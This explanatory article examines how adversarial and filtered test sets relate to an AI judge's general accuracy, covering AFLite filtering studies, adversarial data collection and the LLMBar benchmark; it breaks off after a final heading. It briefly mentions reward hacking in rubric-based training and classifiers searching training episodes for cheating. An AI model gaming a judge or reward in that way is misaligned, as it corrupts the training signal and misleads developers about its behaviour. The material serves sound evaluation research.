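# What tests on adversarial failure cases can and cannot show about an AI judge's general accuracy

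## AI judges, adversarial test cases and what "accuracy" refers to

An AI judge is a model that grades, compares or classifies the outputs of other models. Researchers and developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and older automatic measures, which mostly count the words a response shares with a reference text, miss much of what makes a response good. Judges also make mistakes, so their users test them. Many of these tests consist of adversarial cases, which somebody wrote, searched for or kept because they tend to make a judge or a model fail. Whether a low score on such a test means that the judge is inaccurate in general depends on how the testers chose the cases and which cases "accuracy" refers to.

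Most judges today are large language models that work from written instructions. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) formally defines such a judge as a language model that receives the material to evaluate, combined with a context such as a prompt template, and generates a score, choice, label or sentence as its evaluation. The context belongs in the definition because small changes to a prompt can change the verdict. Two teams that use the same model with different prompts therefore have different judges, and an accuracy figure for one may not hold for the other.

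### The three common forms

A pairwise judge reads a request and two responses and picks the better response or, in some setups, declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study, found that the order of the two responses can sway the choice. The researchers had one model answer each question twice and asked GPT-4 to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases. This was a hard test, because the answers were so alike that people could not always tell them apart, but the researchers still ran their later comparisons in both orders and counted a win only when the verdicts agreed. Pairwise judging can also require many comparisons, since the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems.

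A scoring judge rates one response at a time with a number, often on a scale of 1 to 10 or against a rubric (a written list of criteria). A reward model is a scoring judge whose scores developers use to train a model or to pick among its responses. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a test of judges on students' mathematical work, groups reward modelling, rubric-based grading and educational feedback as tasks that need an absolute judgement of one response. A scoring judge may give the same score to two responses even when a direct comparison would rank one above the other.

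A classifying judge puts an output into a category, such as harmful or harmless, correct or incorrect. Safety work relies heavily on this form. One form can also be converted into another, since comparing two scores gives a choice between outputs and applying a cut-off to a score gives a category.

### Where judges are used

Benchmarks were the first large-scale use of AI judges. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. They proposed AI judges as a cheap substitute for human voters when evaluating chatbots.

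When developers train a model by reinforcement learning against a rubric, the judge's score is the reward, so any bias in the judge enters the training signal directly (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). A judge that favors long answers will train the model to write long answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small language model on medical and scientific questions with five different judges, and found that the choice of judge alone produced a substantial spread in the scores. Most such training uses scores rather than pairwise comparisons, partly because scoring takes less compute. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as training with a scoring judge on the same hardware.

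Judges also filter data. *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (2026) used a GPT-5 judge to decide which pairs of a question and a database query were consistent enough to enter an evaluation set. Human annotators audited 30 of its decisions and agreed with 70% of them. Wrongful rejections can't be detected from later scores, because the rejected pairs are absent from the dataset.

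Safety testing combines several of these uses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an audit of about 4,100 sessions per model. One model probes the target model in simulated situations, and a separate judge model scores the target's behaviour on several dozen dimensions. Other classifiers searched the training episodes for cheating. After release, classifiers block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic accepts that they will also block some benign ones.

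### Gold labels

Testing a judge requires a set of cases with gold labels, the verdicts that count as correct. The tester runs the judge on the cases and compares its verdicts with the labels. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the long-term memory of AI agents, checked its judge on 300 answers. At least two people labelled each answer as correct or incorrect, using the question and a reference answer, and a third person settled disagreements. The judge matched the resulting labels in 278 of the 300 cases (92.67%).

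Gold labels are most reliable when a question has a checkable answer. On matters of taste, or where the criteria are ambiguous, careful raters can disagree, and a majority vote doesn't establish which answer is correct. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) shows that the usual method, choosing the judge that agrees best with the combined labels, can select a judge that performs as much as 34% worse than one chosen by other methods. Unless somebody rechecks the cases, tests built from a judge's failures are especially likely to contain labelling mistakes, because a judge that disagrees with a wrong label appears to have failed.

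### How a case becomes adversarial

In some adversarial cases, a person or model deliberately writes a response to mislead the judge. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool rug. One response reads, in full, "Blot it, don't rub. Dab with cool water and a little wool-safe detergent, then let it dry." The other explains how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt with a hot wash, in a well-organised guide with headings, a list of materials and a friendly closing line. The first response is correct, while the second answers a different question and could ruin the rug. A judge that has learned to associate headings and thoroughness with quality may well prefer the second.

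Other cases become adversarial through selection. In adversarial filtering, the tester runs a chosen model, called the filter model, on a pool of candidate cases and removes the ones it gets right. The remaining cases need not have been designed to mislead. A dataset can also combine the two methods. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) wrote misleading pairs for their LLMBar benchmark and then filtered them.

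*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between writing hard test cases and filtering for them. It compares seven judges on answers to examination-style questions, with errors planted in otherwise good answers. The full set was too easy to separate the judges, most of which scored above 90% on most of the conditions measured, so Li and colleagues made two harder subsets. The first contains 245 items on which at least one of the seven judges had given a wrong verdict. This selection was circular, because the judges' own verdicts determined which items they were tested on. Li and colleagues therefore added a second subset of 139 items, for which they had a model make both answers in each pair harder to tell apart, without looking at any judge's verdicts. The circularity in the first subset does not lower every judge's score equally. An item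 needed only one failure among the seven judges to be included, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still scored 89.7%. If the subset had contained only the items that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got wrong, its score on those same verdicts would have been zero.

A third source is red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a model to make it produce something harmful. Testers save the model's outputs and use a judge to identify the harmful ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests judges on such outputs. The attack usually targets the model that writes the output, not the judge, and nobody selects the outputs for the judge's failures. They may still be hard to classify because they are strange (garbled, half-compliant or presented as a story).

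Natural cases, in contrast to all of these, come from real use, or from a source meant to resemble it, and are chosen without regard to whether a judge fails on them. Natural cases can be difficult, but the difficult ones appear in the same proportion as they do in use.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the mix of cases

A single accuracy figure merges two kinds of error. To separate them, the tester decides which verdict counts as positive. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that the judge marks positive, and specificity is the share of truly negative cases that it marks negative. For a harm classifier, "positive" usually means harmful, so a judge with low sensitivity misses many harmful outputs, and one with low specificity flags many harmless ones. In pairwise tests, the order of the responses is arbitrary, and testers mostly report plain accuracy.

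*Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) used an AI judge to decide whether proposed resolutions to merge conflicts were acceptable. A merge conflict arises when two programmers change the same part of a program in incompatible ways. Against human labels on 292 cases, the judge had an accuracy of 78.1%. With "acceptable" as the positive class, its sensitivity was 64.6%, meaning it rejected more than a third of the good resolutions, and its specificity was 100%, meaning it never accepted a bad one. Rejecting good resolutions was the better kind of error for this study, since accepting bad ones would have inflated every success rate that followed.

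Those percentages imply that 181 of the 292 resolutions were acceptable and 111 were not. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the judge's accuracy would be 96.5% if 10% of the resolutions were acceptable and 68.1% if 90% were. Google Cloud's *Evaluate a judge model* documentation describes balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which does not depend on this mix. It is 82.3% for the merge judge. Balanced accuracy helps when comparing judges across datasets, but it gives each class a weight of one half, and the classes rarely occur in equal proportions.

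### General accuracy

The same arithmetic applies to any division of cases, including the division into ordinary and adversarial ones. The target population is the full range of cases, in their real proportions, about which somebody wants to make a claim: all the replies a company's support chatbot will write next year, for instance. General accuracy is the share of correct verdicts that a judge would give over that population. A stratum is a subgroup of cases of one kind, such as ordinary requests or jailbreak outputs (outputs from attempts to get round a model's safety training). If the strata do not overlap and together cover the whole population, then

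general accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

where each w is a stratum's share of use, each a is the judge's accuracy in that stratum, and the shares add up to 1.

A judge that is right on 90% of ordinary cases and 60% of adversarial ones has a general accuracy of 89.7% if 1% of its use is adversarial (0.99 × 90% + 0.01 × 60%), and 75% if half is (0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60%). Getting every adversarial case right would raise its general accuracy by 0.4 percentage points in the first setting and 20 in the second. A chatbot company and a red team could therefore report very different accuracies for the same judge and both be correct.

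The strata in the formula must be defined without using the judge's verdicts. If one stratum were "cases this judge gets wrong", its accuracy would be zero by definition, and its share of use would be the error rate the tester is trying to measure.

An overall score on a test set is a weighted sum, and the test's designers choose the weights. For *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect the norms of research integrity, human annotators checked two judges on 200 responses from each of five styles of prompt. The judges matched the human majority on 90.8% and 91.5% of the cases with valid verdicts, and agreement was lowest for prompts that hid their purpose. Equal samples are a sensible way to compare the styles, but they give hidden-purpose prompts about a fifth of the weight in the overall figures, which need not match their share of real requests. Anthropic similarly cautions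 that the absolute scores on some dimensions of its audit reflect the mix of scenarios and are mainly useful for comparing models.

*New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. For an adversarial benchmark, the similar questions are also adversarial, so even an excellent estimate of generalized accuracy could be far from the judge's accuracy in use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) states that the inputs in any safety test have to represent the inputs the system will meet in deployment. A larger adversarial test reduces the uncertainty about adversarial cases but doesn't make them more representative of deployment.

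An adversarial test measures only one of the accuracies in the sum, and only for the kind of adversarial case it contains. The accuracies in the other strata and each stratum's share of use have to come from other evidence, unless the adversarial score carries some information about them.

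## Adversarial filtering of language test sets: harder tests, unstable rankings

Scoring models on a full test, and then again on only the cases that one model finds hard, can show how much an adversarial score reveals about general accuracy. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) did this with tests of language understanding in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. Their work predates the common use of language models as judges, and their models answered questions rather than grading answers. But the labels and the tested models stayed the same while the selection of cases changed, so the experiment isolates the effect of selection on scores.

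### How AFLite works

Two of the tests, SNLI and MNLI, concern natural language inference. A model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gives about 33% accuracy. Paid online workers helped write both datasets, and their wording often revealed the answer. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, trained RoBERTa, a strong language model of the time, on SNLI with the first sentence hidden. It still got 72.0% of the cases right.

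AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, is an algorithm for removing cases that are this easy to predict. Sakaguchi and colleagues proposed it in *WinoGrande* (2019), and Le Bras and colleagues supplied a theory and wider tests. It has six steps:

1. Train the filter model on a small sample of the data, then set that sample aside.
2. Run the remaining cases through the filter model and save its internal representation of each one, which is a list of numbers.
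3. Split these cases at random into two parts. Train a simple classifier on one part to predict the labels from the saved numbers, and let it predict the labels of the other part. Repeat with many random splits (Phang and colleagues used 64).
4. Give each case a predictability score: the number of correct predictions for it, divided by the number of all predictions for it. Only classifiers that did not train on the case count.
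5. Remove the most predictable cases, up to a fixed number per round, as long as their score is at least a threshold such as 0.75.
6. Go back to step 3 with what is left. Stop when a round removes fewer cases than the fixed number, or when the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

The filter model affects the score only through its representation of the cases, not through its own answers. The better the representation, the more cases a simple classifier can solve with it.

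On SNLI, filtering with RoBERTa lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 92.6% to 62.6%. The accuracy of individual human annotators, measured against the gold labels, fell from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues concluded that giveaways in the data had probably inflated models' reported accuracy. In support, they showed that training on filtered data raised accuracy on some independent tests. On one part of HANS, a test built to catch models that rely on superficial overlap between the sentences, it rose from 28.2% to 46.3%. They also conceded that AFLite may remove genuinely easy cases. The predictability score is high whether a case's wording gives the answer away or the question is simple.

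### An experiment that changed only the test

Le Bras and colleagues filtered training and test data together, so the 30-point drop reflects both a harder test and different training data. Phang and colleagues separated these effects. They ran AFLite on the training data as usual, and in each round they also applied that round's classifiers to the evaluation cases and removed every case that reached the threshold. They trained no classifiers on the evaluation cases and set no limit on how many a round could remove. With most filter models, the first round removed more than half of the evaluation cases.

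The study used eighteen pretrained models, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters, and each served in turn as the filter model. The study also trained separate copies of all eighteen on the full, unfiltered training data and evaluated these copies on every filtered test. Besides SNLI and MNLI, it used Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, two multiple-choice tests of commonsense reasoning.

The filtered tests were harder for almost every model, and filtering with a stronger model made them harder still. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but no model scored above 45% on the version filtered with the strongest model, DeBERTa v3 Large. The effect was smaller on the two commonsense tests, where most models stayed far above chance.

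The two MNLI figures describe different populations. DeBERTa v3 Large was wrong on 9.2% of the full set. If it was wrong on at least 55% of the cases that survived filtering, those cases made up at most about a sixth of the full set (9.2 ÷ 55). The score on the surviving cases is not enough to calculate the model's 90.8% accuracy on the full set. That calculation also requires the share of cases that survived and the accuracy on the removed cases, which are the other terms in the weighted sum for general accuracy.

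### Unstable rankings

Filtering often changed the order in which the models ranked, which makes the harder tests less useful for comparing them. The order depended on which model had done the filtering, and on MNLI and SNLI the strong filter models distorted it badly. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA the better models still tended to come out ahead, though the exact order varied. On three of the four datasets, the weakest models scored slightly higher as the filter model got stronger. Perhaps they rely on simple rules of thumb, and a weak filter model keeps the cases that break those rules.

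Phang and colleagues offer two interpretations of the unstable rankings. Filtered data may be an unreliable basis for comparing models, or a strong filter model may leave mostly cases on which every model is close to guessing. In the second case, some instability is to be expected, because when all scores lie between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can move a model several places.

Noise near chance probably explains a good part of the result. This is consistent with the order holding up better on the two commonsense tests, where scores stayed higher. But when the tested model and the filter model had the same pretrained base, nearly every model ranked several places lower than on the full set, and none rose. (The weakest had no room to fall.) Noise doesn't easily explain this, because chance alone should have lifted some of the lower-ranked models. A model can therefore lose rank because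 it, or a closely related model, was used as the filter.

### Cases that divide human annotators

Five people labeled each evaluation case in SNLI and MNLI, and a case entered the dataset only if at least three of them chose the same label, which became the gold label. Phang and colleagues measured how often individual annotators agreed with the gold label on the cases that remained after filtering.

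| Filter model | Its accuracy on full MNLI | Agreement on kept MNLI cases | Agreement on kept SNLI cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full set) | – | 88.5% | 88.1% |
| MiniBERTa Small | 60.2% | 87.2% | 85.8% |
| BERT Base | 82.7% | 81.3% | 79.2% |
| RoBERTa Large | 89.6% | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| DeBERTa v3 Large | 90.8% | 73.2% | 73.2% |

By contrast, agreement on the MNLI cases removed in the first round was 90% to 91%, whichever model did the filtering. Agreement on the kept cases averaged 73.2%, and no case can have an agreement below 60%, so at least a third of them had a three-to-two vote, compared with at most 29% of the full MNLI set.

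Some of these votes reflect carelessness, but others reflect reasonable differences in how people read a sentence. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American speakers would probably say no, but some regulators have argued that it does. Accuracy scoring gives full marks for the majority's answer and nothing for the minority's, even when the vote was three to two. By guessing which answer is popular, a model can outscore careful people who report their own judgement. Such cases hardly affect the total score when they are rare, but strong filtering can make them common enough to decide which model comes first.

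Phang and colleagues could not tell how many of the low-agreement cases were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest collecting more labels for these cases and scoring models on how well they predict the whole distribution of human answers. They add that filtering with a varied group of models might make the rankings fairer but would not solve the labelling problem, because filtering favoured contested cases whichever model they used.

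### Tests that people write to fool a model

AFLite selects from existing cases. In adversarial data collection, people write new cases, a model answers each one as it is written, and the cases it gets wrong go into the test. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced ANLI, the best-known dataset of this kind. Workers received a passage and a target label, and wrote a sentence that fitted the label but that the model misclassified. The filter model was BERT Large in the first round and versions of RoBERTa Large in the second and third. AdversarialQA applies the method, with three filter models, to questions whose answer is a span of text in a passage.

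In a smaller experiment, Phang and colleagues trained models on ordinary data and tested them on ANLI and AdversarialQA. About half the models were at chance on the first round of ANLI, and only the largest DeBERTa models clearly beat chance on the later rounds. RoBERTa Large was markedly below chance on the two rounds that workers had written against it. A model can score below chance because the test consists of a related model's mistakes. AdversarialQA was also harder for every model, and harder still when the filter model was stronger. The experiment tested only two of the filter models used to build these datasets, so it is weaker evidence of bias than the AFLite results.

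### The dispute over adversarial benchmarks

ANLI was meant to be a test that researchers could renew whenever models caught up. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the idea into an open web platform. Kiela and colleagues built it because tests were wearing out quickly. Models had reached the ceiling of GLUE, a popular collection of language tests, within a year, yet they still failed simple challenge cases. Kiela and colleagues also argued that the worst case matters more than the average one for systems that people rely on in critical settings. Other people checked the cases that fooled a model, and confirmed model errors made up between 33% and 44% of the submitted cases across the platform's first four tasks.

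Bowman and Dahl shared the worry about saturated tests, but wrote that collecting current models' failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. One objection is that it rewards models for making different errors from the model used to filter the questions. Suppose the filter model handles negation well and numbers badly, and a new model does the reverse. The filtered test will contain many questions about numbers and few about negation, so the new model will look much better even if both make equally many errors overall. The test may also omit skills that the filter model has mastered, although the task still requires them.

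A test set that covers the whole task, with reliable labels and enough cases to detect small differences, is expensive to build. Detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many cases as detecting one from 80% to 81%, and half a million cases with ten labels each would cost over $1 million. Adversarial collection is appealing partly because it avoids this expense, since a few thousand cases can be enough for a hard test.

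Kiela and colleagues had anticipated several of the objections. They proposed using groups of different models as filters, keeping the earlier rounds in the evaluation, and adding natural data so that a test would capture both average and worst cases. They admitted that nobody can allow for models that don't exist yet. Bowman and Dahl accepted occasional adversarial competitions alongside a conventional benchmark. The two sides were therefore closer than their rhetoric suggested, but they still disagreed about whether benchmarks should usually include only cases that a model has failed.

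The critics have the better argument about what an absolute score means. A test made up of one model's mistakes gives that model a zero however rarely it errs, and Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, points out that similar models will also do badly. One could even build a test on which a careful person scores zero, since careful people sometimes disagree with the majority label. Filtering with AFLite's simple classifiers avoids the automatic zero, but Bowman thinks it can still distort an absolute score by any amount. He found published papers that cited ANLI results without mentioning how the cases were chosen, including one that used the results to claim that language models ignore negation. The Dynabench paper took GPT-3's near-chance score on ANLI as evidence that models were far from human performance. GPT-3 had not been used to select the cases, so its score was not forced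 to zero, but other models had failed those cases.

### A randomized comparison

People who try to fool a model may write unusual questions, and the test then keeps only the successful ones. Separating the effects of writing and selection requires comparable questions from people who weren't trying to fool a model. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) collected such questions for *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned workers to three groups. Two groups wrote questions to fool a model (BERT or ELECTRA), and the third wrote ordinary questions with no model present. All three saw the same passages and received the same base pay, and the first two earned a bonus for each question that fooled their model.

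BERT gave exactly the right answer to about 73% of the questions in its original validation set. On the new material, its scores were

- 32.5% on questions from workers with no model present,
- 29.6% on a random sample of the questions meant to fool it, and
- 0% on the questions that did fool it.

The study drew all three new sets from passages on which at least one question had fooled BERT, which may explain part of the fall from 73%. Within those passages, trying to fool BERT lowered its score by only about three points. Keeping only the successful attempts necessarily reduced its score to zero. RoBERTa, which was not used to collect the questions, scored 73.5% on the original validation set and 7.3% on the questions that fooled BERT. The two models shared most of these failures, so using a model other than the filter model gives little protection.

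Writing questions against a live model also changed what people asked about. Of 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when", compared with 50 of the 1,130 questions that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates, so workers had a reason to avoid them. Bowman and Dahl had warned about this effect, in which a test loses coverage of skills that models have mastered.

The study mainly compared the two kinds of question as training data. Models trained on adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests. RoBERTa gained roughly 6 to 10 points on the three parts of AdversarialQA when it trained on questions that had fooled BERT. On ordinary tests from other sources, the pattern mostly reversed. For BERT, standard training data was significantly better on 9 of 12 datasets. Kaushik and colleagues measured what models learn from adversarial data, not what a test score means.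 But if skill on adversarial questions carried over reliably to ordinary ones, training on adversarial questions should have helped on both.

### Evidence from newer models

Recent work repeats the labelling result most clearly for images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used ImageNet, a large image collection whose validation labels people have checked twice. Overall, 11.1% of the labels are wrong, but this rises to 61% among the images that all 66 of Guo's main classifiers get wrong. In a set of questions about pictures, fewer than half the annotators had given the official answer to 19% of the questions overall, and to 66% of those that six vision–language models all got wrong.

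Stricter selection doesn't always produce more disputed answers. AdVQA, a set of picture questions that people wrote to fool models, has a smaller share of them than the ordinary set (10.5% against 19.2%), possibly because its builders removed questions that annotators judged invalid. Guo found that correcting the labels of one filtered benchmark barely changed the ranking of models. This suggests that wrong labels may not affect rankings much, but it doesn't address the instability that comes from changing the filter model, as Phang and colleagues did.

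The evidence for current language models is more indirect, and neither of two recent studies settles whether their rankings shift with the choice of filter model. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, checked whether its filtering favoured the model families involved. But it had kept questions that models correctly refused, so it can't show the effect of keeping questions that models fail. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues, 2025) changed the ranking of models by rewording questions to make a chosen model do worse, so it altered the questions rather than selecting among them.

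*HeurekaBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, still filters this way. It drops multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both answer correctly, to exclude questions a model could answer from memory. On every remaining question, at least one of the two models was wrong, so their accuracies on those answers cannot add up to more than 100%, however capable both are. Tests of judges can inherit these problems too. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) screened several benchmarks, including JudgeBench, for likely labelling mistakes. JudgeBench tests judges on pairs of right and wrong answers by the same model.

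## Natural and adversarial cases side by side: LLMBar

LLMBar allows a direct comparison of a judge's accuracy on ordinary and adversarial cases, because both use the same task and labelling standard. In each case, the judge is given an instruction and two responses and must pick the response that follows the instruction better. The NATURAL part has 100 pairs from existing datasets of human preferences, and the ADVERSARIAL part has 319 pairs in which the worse response tends to look better.

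Zeng and colleagues wanted pairs in which one response was objectively better, which was often not the case in earlier tests. Human annotators had agreed with each other on only 66% of the pairs in AlpacaFarm and 63% in MT-Bench, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### How Zeng and colleagues made the pairs

For NATURAL, they drew pairs at random from AlpacaFarm and from LLMEval², a collection of 15 preference datasets. They read every pair and discarded or rewrote those without an objectively better response. In one discarded pair, the instruction asked for a yes-or-no question, and the original annotator had preferred "Did you have lunch today?" to "Did you attend the meeting?"

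The adversarial pairs come from four methods:

- **Neighbor (134 pairs).** The researchers searched for a second instruction that resembled the first but asked for something different. A weak model answered the first instruction. The misleading response was an existing answer to the second one, usually from a stronger model.
- **GPTInst (92 pairs).** GPT-4 wrote the second instruction and ChatGPT answered it. In one pair, the user asks what "smaller fish to fry" means and the misleading response explains "bigger fish to fry".
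- **GPTOut (47 pairs).** GPT-4 wrote a plausible but unhelpful response directly. For a user who wanted a nickname, it suggested "Nickname".
- **Manual (46 pairs).** The researchers wrote these themselves. In one, the user asks what happened in Catalonia on 1 October 2017. The better response mentions the independence referendum, while the other is a long paragraph about Catalonia that leaves it out.

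The researchers then filtered out the easier candidate pairs. Four judges based on ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5, a weaker model than GPT-4) compared each pair in both orders, producing eight verdicts per pair. The researchers dropped any pair for which more than half the verdicts were right, then checked and edited the rest by hand.

The hand check mattered because the filter also let labelling mistakes through. One instruction asked for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The response labelled correct was 144, and the misleading one explained the general formula. This pair passed the filter, perhaps because the judges rightly rejected 144. Zeng and colleagues then corrected the answer to 96.

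This checking seems to have prevented the problem that Phang and colleagues found, where filtering left a test full of contested labels. Two experts who had not helped build LLMBar judged each of 80 sampled pairs. They agreed on 57 of 60 adversarial pairs (95%) and 18 of 20 natural ones (90%). Bad labels are therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap between the two halves.

### Scores in 2023 and the weights behind them

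Zeng and colleagues showed each pair of responses to a judge twice, once in each order, and averaged the accuracy. The first three columns of figures below are their results. The last two show general accuracy if 5% or 50% of the cases in use are adversarial, calculated from the NATURAL and ADVERSARIAL scores with the weighted-sum formula.

| Judge | NATURAL | ADVERSARIAL | Reported average | 5% adversarial | 50% adversarial |
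|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, best prompt | 96.0% | 82.8% | 85.4% | 95.3% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 93.5% | 73.1% | 77.2% | 92.5% | 83.3% |
| PaLM 2, plain prompt | 82.0% | 60.7% | 64.9% | 80.9% | 71.3% |
| Falcon-180B, plain prompt | 76.0% | 47.6% | 53.3% | 74.6% | 61.8% |
| Reward model trained on human labels | 70.0% | 38.0% | 44.4% | 68.4% | 54.0% |
| LLaMA-2-70B, plain prompt | 77.0% | 32.6% | 41.5% | 74.8% | 54.8% |
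| ChatGPT, plain prompt | 79.0% | 32.0% | 41.4% | 76.6% | 55.5% |

The reported average is the unweighted mean of accuracy on five subsets, NATURAL and four adversarial ones, so adversarial cases carry 80% of the weight. GPT-4 with the plain prompt scored 93.5% on NATURAL and 64.2%, 76.6%, 76.6% and 75.0% on the adversarial subsets, which gives an average of 77.2%. That average would be GPT-4's general accuracy only in a setting where four in five cases were adversarial in the way LLMBar's are.

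The weights also change the ranking of the judges. The reward model is three points ahead of ChatGPT on the reported average but about eight points behind in the 5% column. ChatGPT's reported average is worse than guessing, but by the same formula it would be right about three times in four if adversarial cases were rare.

The best prompt raised GPT-4's reported average by 8.2 points, but the gain in the 5% column is only 2.9 points. About half a point of that comes from the adversarial pairs. The rest comes from judging two or three more pairs in a hundred correctly on NATURAL, which could easily be luck.

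### One name for several scores

Later papers report differently weighted scores under the name LLMBar. Plain GPT-4 scores 77.2% as the mean of the five subsets, 73.1% as the mean of the four adversarial subsets, and 76.5% as the average over all 419 pairs. These differences are small, but they can be much larger for weaker judges.

*VERA* (Xu, Razak and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to update a judge with newly verified verdicts and tests it on four public benchmarks. One is LLMBar, where the reported score is the mean of the four adversarial subsets. The larger judge's score on LLMBar rose from 57.1% to 70.2%, a relative gain of 23%, compared with 5% or less on the other three benchmarks. The abstract reports gains of up to 23% on public benchmarks. The paper states that its LLMBar score covers only adversarial pairs, but someone who reads only the abstract would not know that the largest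 gain comes from them.

In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) pooled all 419 LLMBar pairs and listed LLMBar among five "real-world benchmarks". The majority vote of a five-judge panel was wrong on 37.1% of the LLMBar pairs they tested. On LLMEval², one of the sources of NATURAL, a five-judge panel had an error rate of 21.0%. About 76% of the LLMBar pairs are adversarial, so if the panel's error rate on NATURAL was also 21%, its error rate on the adversarial pairs must have been about 42%, and the pooled figure shows neither rate.

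In a comparison of methods for reducing judges' biases, Liu and colleagues described LLMBar as "419 adversarial instances" and used 200 of them. A random sample of 200 would include about 48 natural pairs. RewardBench, a later test of reward models, also reuses LLMBar pairs, so an overall score can include them without LLMBar being named next to it.

### How natural is NATURAL?

The figure in the 5% column depends mostly on the 93.5%, so it is only as reliable as that number. Zeng and colleagues write that NATURAL reflects performance on a real-world distribution, but they acknowledge that LLMBar needs more varied cases to reflect it better and that it covers only single exchanges. LLMBar's AlpacaFarm instructions came from a language model rather than from users, and a small model from early 2023 wrote the responses.

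The editing moved the pairs further from ordinary use. One AlpacaFarm instruction asked for an "inverted" sentence, which could mean several things. The researchers rewrote it to ask for a syntactic inversion and replaced one of the responses with a correct one. That makes a better test question, but in practice nobody clarifies a user's request before a judge sees the answers.

Removing close calls probably raises the scores. Suppose 20% of the pairs a judge sees in real use have no objectively better response, and their labels reflect an annotator's taste. A judge that matches half of those labels and 93.5% of the rest would agree with 84.8% of all labels. It is reasonable to leave such pairs out of an accuracy figure because no verdict on them is wrong, but anyone reporting that figure should state that it covers only pairs with a clear answer.

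NATURAL is also small. With 100 pairs, the 95% interval around 93.5% is about 5 points either way. If 5% of use is adversarial, nearly all of the statistical uncertainty comes from these 100 pairs rather than the 319 adversarial ones. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 2,300 natural pairs, each with a carefully checked label.

The human comparison is even weaker. Agreement on 18 of 20 pairs is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 70% to 97%. The agreement rate also measures how often two people chose the same response, whereas GPT-4's 93.5% measures how often it matched the gold label. GPT-4's higher number therefore doesn't show that it judged these pairs better than the experts did.

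### Why ChatGPT scored 32%

The filter partly determined ChatGPT's score on the adversarial half. A pair could survive only if at most four of the eight ChatGPT verdicts were right, so the four filtering judges averaged 50% or less on the surviving pairs, however accurate they were on the full pool of candidates. Edits after the filter, like the one to the cube, could change this figure somewhat. The plain prompt in the table and the filter's judges both came from the AlpacaFarm project, so the tested judge was closely related to the judges that had selected the cases. Zeng and colleagues warn that this filtering makes the set harder for ChatGPT.

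Selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. LLaMA-2 was not used in the filter, yet it scored almost the same as ChatGPT on both halves. Perhaps the two models shared many weaknesses, so LLaMA-2 also failed on pairs chosen for ChatGPT's failures, much as RoBERTa also got wrong questions that BERT got wrong. Or the misleading responses may have been good enough to deceive any weak judge, even without a filter. Testing LLaMA-2 on the discarded candidates would help distinguish these explanations.

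Even two versions of one model can differ greatly in accuracy on filtered cases. Zeng and colleagues made an additional set of pairs, again filtered with ChatGPT, in which the instruction asks for an unhelpful answer. With the same prompt, the June 2023 version of ChatGPT was right on 20.3% of these pairs and the March 2023 version on 84.7%.

Falcon's higher adversarial score is misleading for another reason. A judge that always picks whichever response comes first scores 50% when the tester averages over both orders. On the adversarial pairs, Falcon chose the same response in both orders only 39.7% of the time, so much of its 47.6% score comes from choosing by position, regardless of content. ChatGPT and LLaMA-2 scored lower because they more consistently preferred the polished but wrong response. That weakness is serious if the judge's verdicts serve as training rewards, but it doesn't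 make Falcon the better judge.

### The case for the adversarial half

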